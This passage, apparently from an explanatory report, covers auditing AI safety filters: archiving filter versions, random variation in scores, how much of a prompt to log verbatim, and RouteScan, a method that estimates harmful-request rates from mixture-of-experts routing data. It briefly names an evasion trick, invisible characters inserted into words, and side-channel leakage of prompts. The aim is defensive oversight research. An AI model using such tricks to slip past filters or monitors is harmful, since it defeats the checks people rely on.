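For the sample entry, the auditor gets the feature values (0.9, 0.6, 0.8), the score of 0.79 and the action BLOCK. The auditor can also recover the margin of 0.09, which the summary log omits. With this information, the auditor can confirm that the filter followed its rules, but not that the rules were good or that a request for a staff-training email deserved a refusal.

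The method fails if the model no longer exists. An operator can archive its own filters in a modest amount of storage. A filter with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 16 gigabytes, so fifty versions take 800 gigabytes. An operator who rents a filter from another company can't archive it, and so can't check old decisions once the supplier withdraws the model.

The archive also has to include whatever else affected the result. A filter that compares prompts with stored phishing messages may give a different score once someone adds a message to the list. Proofpoint, for example, said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. An auditor of such a product would need to know which rules were in force at the time.

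Some filters can randomly give different results for the same message. For example, a language model asked whether a borderline message is phishing may answer "yes" 60% of the time. If the log records a "yes", a single rerun would give a different answer 40% of the time. An auditor could repeat the question a hundred times and learn that the case was borderline, but couldn't prove that the original answer was "yes". Recording the seed, the number that starts the random process, can make the run repeatable on the same hardware and software. On another machine, small rounding differences may still change a score from 0.7001 to 0.6999, which would change the decision if the threshold is 0.7.

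If the operator has deleted the input, an auditor cannot rerun it unless the person who complained can supply an exact copy that matches a stored hash.

The tool that recomputes decisions needs strict limits, because someone who can run any text through it can get the filter's exact scores without querying the live service. It should accept only inputs that already have a log entry and record every run.

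### How much to keep word for word

The argument for verbatim records is strongest when nobody knows in advance what will matter. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who insert invisible characters between the letters of a word so that a filter misses it but people can still read it. If a program cleans up the text before storing it, those characters disappear and an investigator sees an ordinary sentence. Redaction can also remove the part of a prompt that explains a decision. An operator who chooses what to record can, deliberately or not, leave out evidence of its own mistakes. This matters most to people who have no other way to prove what happened.

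The argument for guarding a detailed log like a cryptographic key is that a single theft can reveal a lot. In one respect a log needs more care than a key, because a company can replace a stolen key, a leaked password or a known threshold, but it can't make people forget that Maria Lopez was ill. The comparison is less helpful for deciding who should have access, because a key is safest if almost nobody handles it, but people have to read an audit log to catch wrongdoing.

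Much of this disagreement is about who can read the records and for how long. For the phishing filter, a reasonable compromise would be to encrypt the original prompts, keep them for about 30 days, and require two people to approve each opening. That would preserve the evidence for most complaints and keep it from nearly everyone who reads the logs. The case for keeping the exact inputs longer is much stronger for a system that decides on loans, because an applicant may go to court years later. No access rule protects information as well as never recording it, so the company still has to ask whether it needs each field.

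### RouteScan: auditing without the prompt

An outside regulator might want to know how many harmful requests a provider receives, without reading anyone's prompts. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes to estimate this number from the activity of the chips that run the model.

The method works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. The experts used vary with the prompt. While the model processes the prompt, before it generates an answer, the provider counts how many threads the GPU assigns to each expert.

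If one layer has four experts and sends each token to two of them, a ten-token prompt creates 20 assignments, which might be split 10, 6, 4 and 0 among the experts. RouteScan turns these counts into shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and adds four measures of how widely the assignments were spread. It does this for every layer. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, then turns the resulting numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

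Lv and colleagues tested four openly available models on two types of graphics card. They paired harmful prompts with harmless versions with nearly the same wording, and tested the classifier on collections of prompts it had not seen in training. In every test, the classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 91.9% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, it classified 85% to 98% of prompts correctly. It also recognised most harmful prompts that attackers had disguised with methods absent from its training data.

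#### What the chip data reveals

The numbers RouteScan collects are computed from the prompt, as an embedding is, so they might also reveal it. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts would produce 1,088 numbers per request. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct invented medical prompts from such data. Their attack recovered no exact names, dates or conditions, and a language model that checked 54 reconstructions found no sensitive facts in them. A separate test found a weak signal of whether a prompt concerned cancer. Of the prompts it rated at least 90% likely to concern cancer, only about half did.

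These results are encouraging but cover only the attacks the researchers tried. Earlier researchers have used similar chip measurements to spy on users' prompts, so a provider should restrict access to this data too.

#### Limits as an audit tool

RouteScan applies only to mixture-of-experts models, and Lv and colleagues did not test it on the largest commercial models. It examines only the prompt, so it can't show whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer. The regulator also has to trust the provider to report the measurements honestly.

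Harmful and harmless prompts were about equally common in the tests, which is unlikely in real traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful and the classifier is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It flags 90 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A regulator who knew these error rates could still estimate roughly how common harmful requests were, but someone would have to read the prompts, or run another filter on them, to find the 90 harmful ones among the 10,080 flagged.
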